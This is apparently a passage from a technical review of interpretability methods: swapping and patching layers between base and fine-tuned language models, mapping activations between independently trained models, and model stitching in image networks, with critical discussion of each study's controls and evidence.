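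Zhou trained both versions three times on each of two base models and applied the four-cell test at the first answer token on 468 new prompts. The score compared the correct token with the most probable wrong one.

| Base model | Run | Interaction, familiar instruction | Interaction, made-up code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
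| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The made-up codes raised the interaction in all six comparisons, by an average of +5.56 logits on Qwen and +4.18 on Llama. Zhou's explanation is that the base model has already learned to interpret "answer in JSON", so its early layers give the new late layers a usable request. The base model has no meaning for "DAX", so the descendant's early layers have to learn to interpret it. The late layers could in principle have learned the whole translation instead, because the base model's state still carries information about the code.

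The two versions learned equally well, with at least 99.8% of answers in the right format, and their weights changed by similar amounts. The original method picked a different wrong token for each version in all but 2 of the 468 pairs, so Zhou replaced it during the study with one shared token before combining the results. The result doesn't depend entirely on the choice of wrong token. Using only the logit of the correct token, the shift was still +4.13 on Llama and +2.15 on Qwen, although the lower end of the interval for Qwen is barely above zero (+0.06 to +5.05).

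The evidence for a shift in the interaction is much stronger than the evidence for its absolute value. Five of the six Llama interactions are negative, including two of the three for made-up codes, so in Llama the new late layers usually worked better on the base model's state than on their own model's state. The shift also varies threefold between runs of the same experiment, and the experiment covers only two base models and one simple task. Still, it shows that models can learn the same answers while dividing the work differently between their layers, a difference that can't be found by comparing their outputs.

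### Moving the boundary

Zhou's main tests keep the boundary between two halves of a network fixed and examine how the halves work together. Moving the boundary from layer to layer can show which weights are responsible for a change in behavior. *Represented but misread* does this for judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a text, joining the first layers of one version of OLMo 2 or Apertus to the remaining layers of another version. With the boundary at either end of the network, the hybrid should behave like one of the original models, and its score was within 0.05 of that model's in 15 of 16 cases.

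The weights responsible for the change in authorship judgments were in the early layers, but the state patches described in the previous section transferred the same change from the middle layers onward, through the tokens after the text. As in the month experiment, a change in early weights took effect in later layers. The location of the responsible weights also depends on the task. Fine-tuning also made the same models better at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and the weights responsible for that improvement were in the middle layers.

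### Weight patching

Swapping whole blocks of layers can't show which heads or neurons fine-tuning changed. *Weight Patching* instead copies the weights of one component at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, then runs the patched model on the same prompt.

The difference from an activation patch is easiest to see by writing a component's output as f(w, z), where w stands for its weights and z for the input it receives from earlier layers. In the base model the output is f(w_base, z_base). The two patches replace it with

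activation patch: f(w_tuned, z_tuned)

weight patch: f(w_tuned, z_base)

A patched activation reflects changes in both a component's weights and its inputs. Activation patching can therefore single out a component that only passes on an earlier change, as may have happened with the 17 heads in the medical-advice experiment. Copying such a component's weights has no effect, because they are the same in both models. Copying the weights that fine-tuning changed creates the signal in the base model, whose own components then pass it on.

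A weight patch can also miss a component that matters, and the four-cell test shows why. If a component's new weights are useful only with the new input, copying the weights alone will have little effect, even though the behaviour requires the change in weights. A high score is therefore good evidence that a component's weights contribute to the behaviour, but a low score is much weaker evidence that they don't.

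For a neuron in an MLP layer, the method replaces the weights that determine when the neuron is active and those that write its output to the residual stream. For an attention head, it replaces the query weights, which help determine which positions the head attends to, and the output weights. It leaves out the key and value weights because several heads share them in many current models. This makes the comparison uneven, because a head whose important changes were in its key or value weights would score too low.

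Long answers are hard to score one token at a time, so *Weight Patching* measures an internal state instead. It computes a steering vector from the tuned model's activations with and without an instruction, and uses the layer where adding this vector to the base model best restores the behaviour. It then gives each component a recovery score based on similarity to the vector. The main experiments cover three Llama pairs with 3 to 13 billion parameters and six instructions, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. Other instructions in the benchmark gave vectors too weak to use, so the findings may not apply to them.

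On the capital-letters task, activation patches pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patches to neurons in the early layers. The two rankings had few components in common. Disabling a few of the middle heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. The early neurons mattered in both tests, as did neurons in later layers, which seemed to turn the instruction into specific words. The paper concludes that early neurons create the signal, middle heads collect and route it, and late neurons carry it out.

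To connect the heads with the neurons, the paper traced which neurons feed into the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average, weight patching had also selected about 35% of the traced neurons. This overlap is weaker support than it looks because the two procedures are not independent. Tracing multiplies each neuron's weight change by an estimate of how much that change would help, and the screening step for weight patching does much the same.

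The approximate screening method is necessary because testing every neuron is slow. Exact weight patching took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the largest, while screening took less than half a minute for each. Screening found 80% of the 1,000 most important neurons in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest, so the results for individual neurons in larger models are less certain.

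Copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model restored a substantial part of its ability to follow the six instructions, and sets chosen by weight patching did better than sets chosen by activation patching. The paper also used the scores to merge models with different specialities, giving each model more influence over the components where it scored highest. An instruction-following model and a coding model merged this way scored 54.0 on the instruction benchmark, compared with 40.3 for a plain average of their weights and 35.5 for the instruction-following model alone. The method produced a better merged model, but preserving an ability that one of the originals already had can't fully explain a score so far above both.

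### Transplanting modules between generations

In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied larger parts, whole weight matrices from attention and MLP layers, without tracing any mechanism. They worked with Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, two small Microsoft models, and with Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. They ranked the matrices by how much the average size of their outputs differed between the two models in each pair, then copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 from the better model into the weaker one, with no further training.

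The test used 50 maths questions, with limits on answer length ranging from 32 to 512 tokens. The 300% recovery at 32 tokens rests on very few answers. Phi-3 answered 3 questions correctly, its donor Phi-3.5 answered 4, and the patched Phi-3 answered 6. Because 32 tokens leave little room for working, a patch that made the model state its answer sooner could raise the score without improving its maths. At 128 tokens, patching Phi-3.5 raised its score from 8 correct answers to 13, close to the 15 of its donor, Phi-3. At 512 tokens, patching the base version of Gemma raised its score from 3 to 7, while its instruction-tuned donor scored 15.

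Yoon and colleagues' experiment lacks the controls to show that abilities are located in small, portable modules, though they take these gains as evidence of it. They chose the best number of matrices using the same 50 questions on which they report the gains. They also give no results for randomly chosen matrices or for matrices selected on a different task, so copying any 64 matrices from a better model might help.

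Comparing different blocks of layers is a step towards such a control. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) takes two versions of one base model, one fine-tuned to reason in English and the other in another language, and copies blocks of layers from the English version into the other. Accuracy improved materially only when the block included the middle layers. When only early layers were swapped, the model still reasoned in its own language but gained little of the English version's ability.

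*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swaps attention patterns between checkpoints rather than weights, but it shows how useful random controls can be. Swapping the patterns in a band of middle layers transferred about 72% of the behavioural difference in Tulu and 61% in OLMo. Twenty random sets of six layers from outside the proposed circuit all transferred less than 30% in each model. An earlier run used only two random sets per condition, and one of them transferred 47% in Tulu.

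## Mapping one model's activation space onto another's

Independently trained models, unlike a model and its fine-tuned version, use different coordinates, so copying raw activations between them fails. Suppose the donor stores the vector (3, 1) for some prompt, and its next layer reads the first coordinate, which is 3. The recipient stores the same content rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 3), and its next layer reads the second coordinate, which is also 3. If a researcher inserts the donor's raw (3, 1) into the recipient, the next layer reads 1 instead. The researcher first has to apply the rotation that turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3) and the recipient's next layer reads 3.

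With real models, nobody knows the rotation in advance, or whether a rotation is enough. Researchers estimate an alignment map from the activations both models produce on the same text, a method called direct matching. Task-loss matching instead trains the map to improve the combined network's performance.

### Pairing tokens and layers

The researcher runs both models on the same text and collects the activations in two matrices, X for the donor and Y for the recipient. Row i must come from the same piece of text in both matrices. General text is the safest choice, because a map fitted on task examples can learn the task as well as the change of coordinates.

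Pairing the rows is easy if the models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If they don't, the seventh token of one model may cover different letters from the seventh token of the other. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each recipient token with the first donor token that ends at the same character or later. If the recipient splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able" and the donor splits it into "unbeliev" and "able", both "un" and "believ" are paired with "unbeliev". The pairing is imperfect because the donor's state for "unbeliev" already reflects letters that the recipient hasn't processed at "un". Researchers can avoid this by averaging the states over a whole word or sentence, or by using only the last token of each prompt, by which point both models have processed the whole prompt.

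Gorbett and Jana used such pairs to map one model's final state into another's, then used the second model's output layer to generate text. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, text quality correlated strongly (0.90) with how often the two tokenizers produced the same token at the same position. The tokenizers agreed on at least 67% of tokens in the model pairs that produced good text, and on at most 24% in those that failed. Poor pairing may not be the only reason for the failures, because an output layer can only produce tokens from its own vocabulary, and models with similar tokenizers may be alike in other ways.

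The researcher also has to decide which layers correspond, usually by relative depth. If the donor has 32 layers and the recipient has 16, layer 8 of the recipient goes with layer 16 of the donor. Terminal matching counts back from the output instead, so layer 8 of the recipient goes with layer 24 of the donor. Researchers can also measure how similar the layers' activations are and pick the best match, as *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) does for models from the same family.

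### The main kinds of map

In the formulas below each activation is a row, so XW applies the matrix W to every activation in X. The most restrictive map is orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

Singular value decomposition factors XᵀY into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation, written UΣVᵀ. The best W is UVᵀ, which keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch. Procrustes preserves every length and angle, so it assumes that the two models' activations have the same shape and size and differ only in orientation.

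An affine map can also stretch, shear and shift the activations:

minimise ‖XW + 1bᵀ − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The term 1bᵀ adds the same vector b to every row. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with λ > 0 it is ridge regression, which penalises large weights to make the fit more stable. After subtracting the average of each column from X and Y, the solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

and b then makes the averages match. An affine map assumes that each of the recipient's coordinates is a weighted sum of the donor's coordinates plus a constant.

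A low-rank map assumes that the models share only k directions. Csiszárik and colleagues give the formula. They take the least-squares map W, decompose its output as XW = USVᵀ, and keep the first k columns of V:

W_k = W V_k V_kᵀ

Finally, the map can be a small neural network, such as

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and x is a column. This assumes little more than that the donor's state determines the recipient's. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) keeps its map linear for this reason, arguing that a nonlinear map can bend separate regions in different ways and force a match between incompatible spaces. The looser the map, the less a successful transfer reveals about the models.

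When the two models have different widths, W isn't square, so it can't be a true rotation. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) pads the shorter vectors with zeros until the widths match, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) does the same. Padding lets the formula apply but doesn't add the missing information. States from a donor with 2,048 coordinates still fill at most 2,048 of a wider recipient's 4,096 dimensions. In the other direction, any linear map has to discard at least 2,048 of the donor's dimensions. The loss may be small in practice if the activations vary along far fewer directions than the width allows.

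### A rotation between monolingual models

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared three of these maps on a set of small transformers called Goldfish. Each model learned a single language from its own text, but all the models compared have 12 layers and a width of 768. For each language pair, the researchers used about 5,000 sentences and their translations, fitting the maps on 80% of the pairs and testing them on the other 20%. For each test sentence, they mapped the donor's state into the recipient's space and checked whether the nearest of the recipient's states belonged to the translation. The table gives averages for the final layer.

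| Map | Correct translation nearest | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw state) | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Procrustes | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The rotation found the right sentence most often, even though the other two maps came closer to the recipient's states on average. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the looser maps reduce the error by stretching some directions more than others, which distorts the angles that the nearest-neighbour test relies on.

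The English donor then read a prompt such as "The capital of France is", while the recipient read the same kind of prompt in its own language about a different country. At the country's name, the researchers replaced the recipient's state with the donor's rotated state in every layer from a chosen one through the last. They counted a patch as successful if it made the capital of the donor's country more likely. Random vectors with the same average and spread as the donor's activations succeeded about half the time, as expected by chance.

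The rotated states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases across five recipient languages. Copying from another prompt within the recipient itself, the best result one could expect, succeeded in 76% to 98%. Raw English states did worse than chance. A raw copy also gives the recipient a definite but wrong value in the opening example. The affine map again did worse than the rotation, even though its reconstruction error was lower.

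The paper counts any increase in the probability of the donor's capital as a success, even if the recipient would still name another city, so its claim that the patch "flips" the prediction to the donor's answer is stronger than its measure supports. The researchers also chose the starting layer for each language by looking at the results. A follow-up between English and German avoided that problem by using one fixed starting layer for seven kinds of fact. The rotation beat the random vectors on all seven, and clearly on the four with the most examples.

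The rotation works despite a large error. At layer 8, the difference between the rotated states and the recipient's own was 79% to 93% as large as the recipient's states. Roughly 70% of this error lay outside the 50 directions along which the recipient's states vary most, and Zhou and colleagues infer that this part does little harm. The patching results partly support this inference, but a direction with little variance can still matter. Csiszárik and colleagues found in image networks that the variance along a direction is a poor guide to how much information it carries.

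Gorbett and Jana conclude instead that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B are compatible only in the last one or two layers. Mapping Qwen's final state into Llama's output layer gave 70% on 100 exam questions, and the reverse gave 58%. Both scores matched the donor's own. Maps at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth all gave 0%. However, they read every mapped state through the recipient's output layer, and they don't mention running the recipient's remaining layers first. Llama's own state at layer 8 also needs processing by later layers before the output layer can use it, so the zeros don't show that middle layers can't be mapped. In the Goldfish models, the rotation matched sentences best at layers 6 to 8 of 12.

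### Matching many layers to many layers

All of these methods pair each recipient layer with one donor layer. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead build each recipient layer from a weighted mix of all the donor's layers. Their method, MATCHA, takes the state of the last token at every donor layer, so X now has one row per layer. It computes a table of weights

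α = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

with one row for each recipient layer and one column for each donor layer. Q holds a learned vector of length d for each recipient layer, and K comes from the donor's activations through a learned matrix. The softmax makes the weights in each row positive with a sum of 1. Layer 10 of the recipient might, for example, draw 50% of its mix from the donor's layer 12 and 25% each from layers 11 and 13. Because K depends on the prompt, so do the weights. A second step converts the mixed states into the recipient's coordinates:

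Z = αXW, mapped states = Z + FF(Z)

where FF is a small two-layer network. The same W and FF serve every layer.

Sudakov and colleagues fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 1,000 prompts for fitting and 300 for testing. Their main score is how often the recipient state nearest to the mapped one belongs to the same prompt. The best fixed pairing scored 0.73 for models with the same number of layers, 0.76 when the donor had more layers and 0.69 when it had fewer. MATCHA raised these scores to 0.83, 0.85 and 0.81, with the largest gains between model families. (The paper labels the groups by size but sorts them by depth, so a 3-billion-parameter Qwen with 36 layers counts as "bigger" than a 7-billion-parameter one with 28.)

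The improvement nearly disappears on the one measure that uses the recipient's output layer, where MATCHA beat the best fixed pairing by at most 0.014. The mapped states are therefore much easier to match to the right prompt, but they reproduce the recipient's predictions only slightly better. A probe for detecting wrong answers also transferred slightly better with MATCHA than with fixed pairings. The paper reports that steering vectors related to refusal transferred better through MATCHA's maps than through the alternatives.

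The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, but each recipient layer draws on a band of neighbouring donor layers. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between layers is many-to-many. Keeping only the strongest donor layer for each recipient layer made the results much worse, although this is a harsh test for a map that learned to use all of them. The version that matched layers by relative depth is a fairer comparison because it was trained with a single donor layer from the start, and it also performed worse than the full map. But the residual stream changes gradually, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. A mix may do better because it averages out noise, and weight can shift between similar layers with little effect on the result. The bands are therefore weak evidence that a recipient layer combines the functions of several donor layers.

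It is harder to explain this way why the weights depend on the prompt. When Sudakov and colleagues replaced the prompt-dependent weights with one learned set for all prompts, every retrieval score fell. Models from different families may therefore reach the same point in their processing at different depths on different prompts.

### What can spoil a fitted map

The mapped vector may have the wrong length. A rotation keeps the donor's lengths, so if the recipient in the opening example stored its content ten times larger, as (−10, 30), the rotated vector would still have 3 where the recipient's own vector has 30. Least squares tends to make vectors too small because it replaces whatever the donor's state can't predict with the average. If the donor accounts for half of the variance in the recipient's states, the mapped states vary only about 70% as far from the average as real ones. A patch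 that is too small also gives too much weight to what later layers add to the stream.

Rescaling the activations before the fit and reversing this afterwards corrects for differences in scale. Sudakov and colleagues use one average and one standard deviation for each layer, which stops layers with large activations from dominating the fit. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* rescales every coordinate separately.

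Separate rescaling matters because of massive activations, which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes as a few extreme, nearly constant values in fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at punctuation-like delimiters. They can be several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary values, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) gives the common explanation that an attention head has to distribute all of its attention even when nothing in the text is relevant, and models often learn to send the excess to the first token.

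Such values can dominate a least-squares fit. If ordinary coordinates are around 1 and one coordinate is 1,000, a 5% error in the large one adds 2,500 to the squared error, as much as an error of 1 in each of 2,500 ordinary coordinates. The fit then mostly reduces error in a value that carries almost no information about the text. The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of the fit and keep the recipient's own state there during the patch, since its attention heads may rely on the large value. Sudakov and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by using only last tokens. Zhou and colleagues reduce it by giving later tokens more weight in their sentence averages. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that massive activations persist across layers but shrink in the last ones, so a map that works at the final layer may need more care at middle layers.

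A third danger is fitting the map on too little text. An affine map from a 4,096-wide donor to a 3,584-wide recipient has about 14.7 million weights. With fewer than 4,096 paired activations, ordinary least squares can usually reproduce the fitting data exactly and still fail on new text. Even a large number of tokens may come from only a few passages and repeat much of the same information, so the test set should contain whole passages left out of the fit. Too little data may have hurt one of the simpler methods in Sudakov and colleagues' comparison, which fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers, using about 1,000 prompts for models whose states have at least 1,536 coordinates. MATCHA's shared map is fitted on every layer of every prompt, so its lead over that method may come partly from having more data.

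The text used to fit the map also matters. In another experiment, Gorbett and Jana trained a topic classifier on the recipient model's text embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text), then gave it embeddings mapped from another model. When the map was fitted on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, accuracy on news topics was 71% to 86%, compared with 92% to 93% for the recipient's own embeddings. On a set of encyclopedia categories, it was only 54% to 80%, compared with 99%. Adding 128 examples from the category task to the fitting data raised this to between 94% and 97%. The general text had left out directions that the classifier needed, and a patch could fail for the same reason even if the models shared the relevant feature.

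### An informal test across model families

A small study posted on a research forum in 2026 found much weaker transfer between model families. The author, who described it as a first interpretability project, compared Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. CKA similarity, corrected for a known upward bias, averaged 0.61 across layers for two Llama models, but only 0.05 to 0.11 for models from different families. The author then fitted linear maps on 10,000 general texts and tested them with probes.

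Between the two Llama models, a bridge limited to 128 directions let a probe tell sports news from other news with 97% accuracy, close to the 98.6% of a probe trained on the recipient. With 32 directions or fewer, the probe did little better than guessing. Between Gemma and Qwen, accuracy was 71% on the same task, 64% on detecting toxic text, and no better than chance on judging whether a review was positive. The author concluded that models from different families share broad features of language, but not enough for practical use.

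Some of the results suggest technical problems. Fitting the bridge on the news texts should have made the news task easier, but accuracy between Gemma and Qwen dropped to 50%. In a test of next-word prediction, the probes for Gemma and Qwen were right 67% and 75% of the time, yet the two models agreed in only 10% of cases. If both had been predicting the same word at the same point in the same texts, they would have had to agree at least 42% of the time. The models use different tokenizers, so they were probably predicting from different points in the text.

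The study tested bridges on only one pair of models from different families, and that pair was a poor choice because it included Gemma. Gorbett and Jana trace Gemma's poor results with other families to its tokenizer, and Sudakov and colleagues also got their weakest alignments with Gemma. The study never inserted a mapped state into a running model, so it didn't test whether the recipient could use one.

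## Model stitching: running one network's early layers into another's late layers

Model stitching tests whether a recipient can use a mapped state by replacing its early layers altogether. The researcher runs the donor up to layer i, passes the resulting state through an alignment map A, and lets the recipient's layers after layer j compute the output. With D≤i for the donor's first i layers and R>j for the recipient's layers after j, the stitched network is

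F(x) = R>j(A(D≤i(x)))

Model stitching is the same operation as the layer swaps between related models, with a map A added at the join. The weights on both sides stay frozen, so the researcher trains only A. Most papers keep A affine. A acts the same way at every image position or transformer token, so it can't move information between them.

The stitching penalty is the performance lost relative to the intact recipient:

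penalty = performance of R − performance of F

If the recipient classifies 92% of images correctly and the stitched network 89%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. Many papers instead report the ratio, here about 97%, and call it relative accuracy. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) defines a similar quantity, the excess stitching risk, and shows that kernel alignment, a family of scores that includes CKA, can bound a stitched network's error. It also suggests stitching from an untrained donor to measure how much of the task the map learns on its own.

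Researchers can fit A by direct matching, with the recipient's own state R≤j(x) as the target:

minimise the average of ‖A(D≤i(x)) − R≤j(x)‖

They can also use task-loss matching, which leaves that state out of the calculation:

minimise the average of loss(F(x), y)

Here y can be either the correct label or the intact recipient's output. Most of the dispute about stitching is over which one to use.

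### Early experiments on image networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*. They joined the lower half of one convolutional image network to the upper half of another through a trained layer. According to Csiszárik and colleagues, many of these hybrids were nearly as accurate as the original networks. When the join was in an early layer, stitching sometimes worked even if the two networks had been trained on different tasks, which suggested that early layers compute generic features.

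In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used the method to compare networks. They found that even networks with very different architectures, such as a transformer and a ResNet, could work together after stitching.

Csiszárik and colleagues, working independently in the same year, compared the two ways of training the map. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture from different random starts and joined them at one layer at a time, averaging the results over 10 runs. They used a plain ten-layer network and a ResNet-20, which sorted the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, and Inception V1, which predicted 40 attributes of faces.

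With task-loss matching, the stitched ResNet-20 was nearly as accurate as the recipient. The worst join, after the first layer, kept 80% of the recipient's accuracy. Direct matching did much worse and failed completely at several layers, although it worked fairly well in roughly the first half of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of the ten-layer network. Wider networks stitched better.

Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network trained on faces to one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and the stitched network lost surprisingly little accuracy. The two networks may have learned the same features despite their different data, or the trained map between them may be able to make the stitched network work even if their features differ.

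### Success without matching

Task-loss matching does not require the mapped state to resemble anything the recipient would produce itself. Suppose the donor's late layers have sorted images into ten tight clusters, one for each category. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, an affine map can usually send ten points to any ten targets. For each category, training only has to find a state that makes the recipient give the right label and map the cluster to it. The stitched network will be accurate even if the two models share nothing except the list of categories.

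Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found the pattern one would expect from this. They trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered combinations, joining every block of the donor to every block of the recipient. A state from any donor layer worked well in every recipient layer at the same relative depth or earlier, though they had expected each donor layer to fit only one or two recipient layers at a similar depth. Even a state from the end of the donor could go into the beginning of the recipient, whose layers then processed it again. Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding layers, so their experiments couldn't reveal this.

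When either network was untrained, the stitched network was inaccurate at almost every join, so the maps weren't powerful enough to solve the task by themselves. However, this control doesn't rule out the cluster explanation, because an untrained donor hasn't sorted the images into clusters.

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the map was "hacking" the recipient by giving it unrealistic states. To test this, they compared maps trained on the task with maps trained to imitate the recipient's states. The task-trained maps usually produced states further from the recipient's own, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than predicted, and they considered the result inconclusive. They suggested another explanation, that late layers preserve more detail about the image than researchers usually assume.

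Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, provide stronger evidence of unrealistic states. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10, then tested whether stitching could identify corresponding layers. Each layer should be most similar to itself within a single network, and to the layer at the same position in another network with the same architecture. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer.

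| Method | Within one ResNet | Within one ViT | Between ResNets | Between ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

When a layer is stitched to itself, the correct map is the identity, which changes nothing, and training started there. Task-loss matching still often gave some other layer a higher score. This happened partly because most of the stitched networks were about as accurate as the recipient, so tiny differences in score decided which layer ranked first. If almost every pair of layers scores high, a high score is also poor evidence that any particular pair is alike.

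Balogh and Jelasity then trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish the recipient's normal states from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detector could completely separate the states produced by task-loss matching from the recipient's own, even with some layers stitched to themselves. With direct matching, the mapped states looked normal to the detector whenever the stitched network was accurate. The task-loss results show that the recipient can give the right answer from states unlike any it normally produces. They don't prove that these states cause the misleading scores, because a detector may react to harmless differences.

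Balogh and Jelasity point out that task-loss matching is still useful for showing that two states are dissimilar. If a map trained only for accuracy still fails, the donor's state probably lacks information the recipient needs, or contains it in a form that an affine map can't extract.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found even more extreme cases. They stitched together models with very different biases, and stitched models trained on different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers trained on ImageNet or MNIST's handwritten digits. Even clustered random noise worked in place of a donor's state. Noise contains no visual features, so the only information the recipient can have received is which cluster each input belonged to, as in the ten-cluster example. Smith and Marcu (2024), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, had already argued that two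 models can make the same predictions while representing very different information.

### Stricter ways of stitching

In direct matching, the map's target for each input is the recipient's own state, so training cannot substitute a more convenient target. Balogh and Jelasity recommend the method for this reason. Its perfect scores within one network are weak evidence, since a map that changes nothing gives an exact match there. The comparison between ResNets is better evidence, and there direct matching did far better than task-loss matching. But between ViTs, its accuracy score was barely better than guessing, and even CKA found the corresponding layer only about a third of the time. Language models are also transformers, so the recommendation may not carry over to them.

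Another test by Balogh and Jelasity supports direct matching for both architectures. They removed more and more directions from a layer's state and measured how much a probe's accuracy fell. A good similarity score should fall as the probe's accuracy does. Across three datasets and both architectures, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching scored by accuracy, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

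Direct matching can also be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the recipient's later layers don't use. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments, direct matching failed at several layers where task-loss matching succeeded. Some of those successes may have been misleading, but a failed direct match alone is weak evidence that two models have different features.

Restricting the map is another way to limit misleading successes. A rotation can't send ten clusters to ten arbitrary targets, because it preserves the distances between them. But a stricter map gives lower similarity scores. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. For every pair, an affine map reproduced the target state better than a rotation with rescaling, which did better than a rotation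 alone. This has to happen when each class of maps includes the next, so a similarity score means little unless researchers report which maps they allowed.

Neither remedy works if the two models rely on different clues that always occur together. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a donor on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the category. Without the pixel, the donor did only slightly better than chance. They stitched it to a normal classifier, using images that contained the pixel. In the deep layers, every way of training the map gave high similarity, including direct matching. Each cat picture contained both a cat and the "cat" pixel, so the map could learn to translate one clue into the other.

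Their solution, invariance-aware stitching, separates such clues by using artificial images. For each ordinary image x, they start with random noise and adjust it until the donor's early layers produce almost the same state as they do for x:

D≤i(x′) ≈ D≤i(x)

The donor's later layers can't distinguish x′ from x, but the recipient may respond very differently to the two images. The researchers train the map on the artificial images, using the recipient's response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the recipient also responds to x′ as it does to x, the map learns a correct translation. If the donor's state depends only on the coloured pixel, x′ may contain that pixel and otherwise be noise, so the recipient's response to it has nothing to do with cats and the map learns nothing useful.

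With this method, the measured similarity between the pixel-based donor and the normal classifier quickly fell to chance. It also largely prevented the map from using giveaway pixels that were absent from both networks' training data.

This test may be too strict. The measured similarity also fell for a donor that differed from the recipient only in its random starting weights. Two networks could share all the features that matter in photographs and still respond differently to artificial images. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images slightly altered to cause errors, were more similar to each other on this test than ordinary networks were. This suggests that some of the differences the test finds are quirks of ordinary training. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check the results against.

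### Stitching in both directions

A stitch from donor to recipient may succeed when the reverse stitch fails. Almudévar and Ortega use information theory to explain why a claim of similarity needs both. Let Y be the correct answer, and let Z_D and Z_R be the two models' states. The states are functionally similar for this task if neither gives any further information about Y once the other is known:

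I(Y; Z_R | Z_D) = 0 and I(Y; Z_D | Z_R) = 0

Here I(Y; Z_R | Z_D) is the conditional mutual information, the amount that Z_R adds to what Z_D already reveals about Y.

If the states are similar in this sense, a good stitch must exist in each direction. Each donor state has a set of recipient states that occur on the same inputs. Once the donor state is known, the differences between these recipient states give no further information about Y. A map could therefore pick one of them at random, in proportion to how often each occurs, and the recipient's late layers would do as well on average as with their real input. A map that always picks the one with the lowest average loss would do at least as well. The same argument works from recipient to donor, so if either direction has no good stitch, the states are not functionally similar.

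A single good stitch is weaker evidence. A map can't add information about Y that the donor's state lacks, so if the recipient's late layers make full use of their normal input, a perfect stitch shows that the donor's state is at least as informative as the recipient's, and possibly much more. For example, a layer is a perfect map from its input to its output, but if it discards information, no map can recover that information from the output.

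Hernandez and colleagues found that stitches worked from late layers to early ones but not the other way round. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof allows any function as a map and their maps were linear. An early state contains the information needed to classify the image, but a linear map can't replace the layers it skips. A late state has lost much of the detail but still contains the category, which is all the task requires.

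Almudévar and Ortega extend their theory to limited maps by counting only the information that a given class of maps can use. They recommend stitching in both directions and reporting the lower relative accuracy. Across their 12,459 pairs of layers, the two directions often gave similar results, but large differences were also common.

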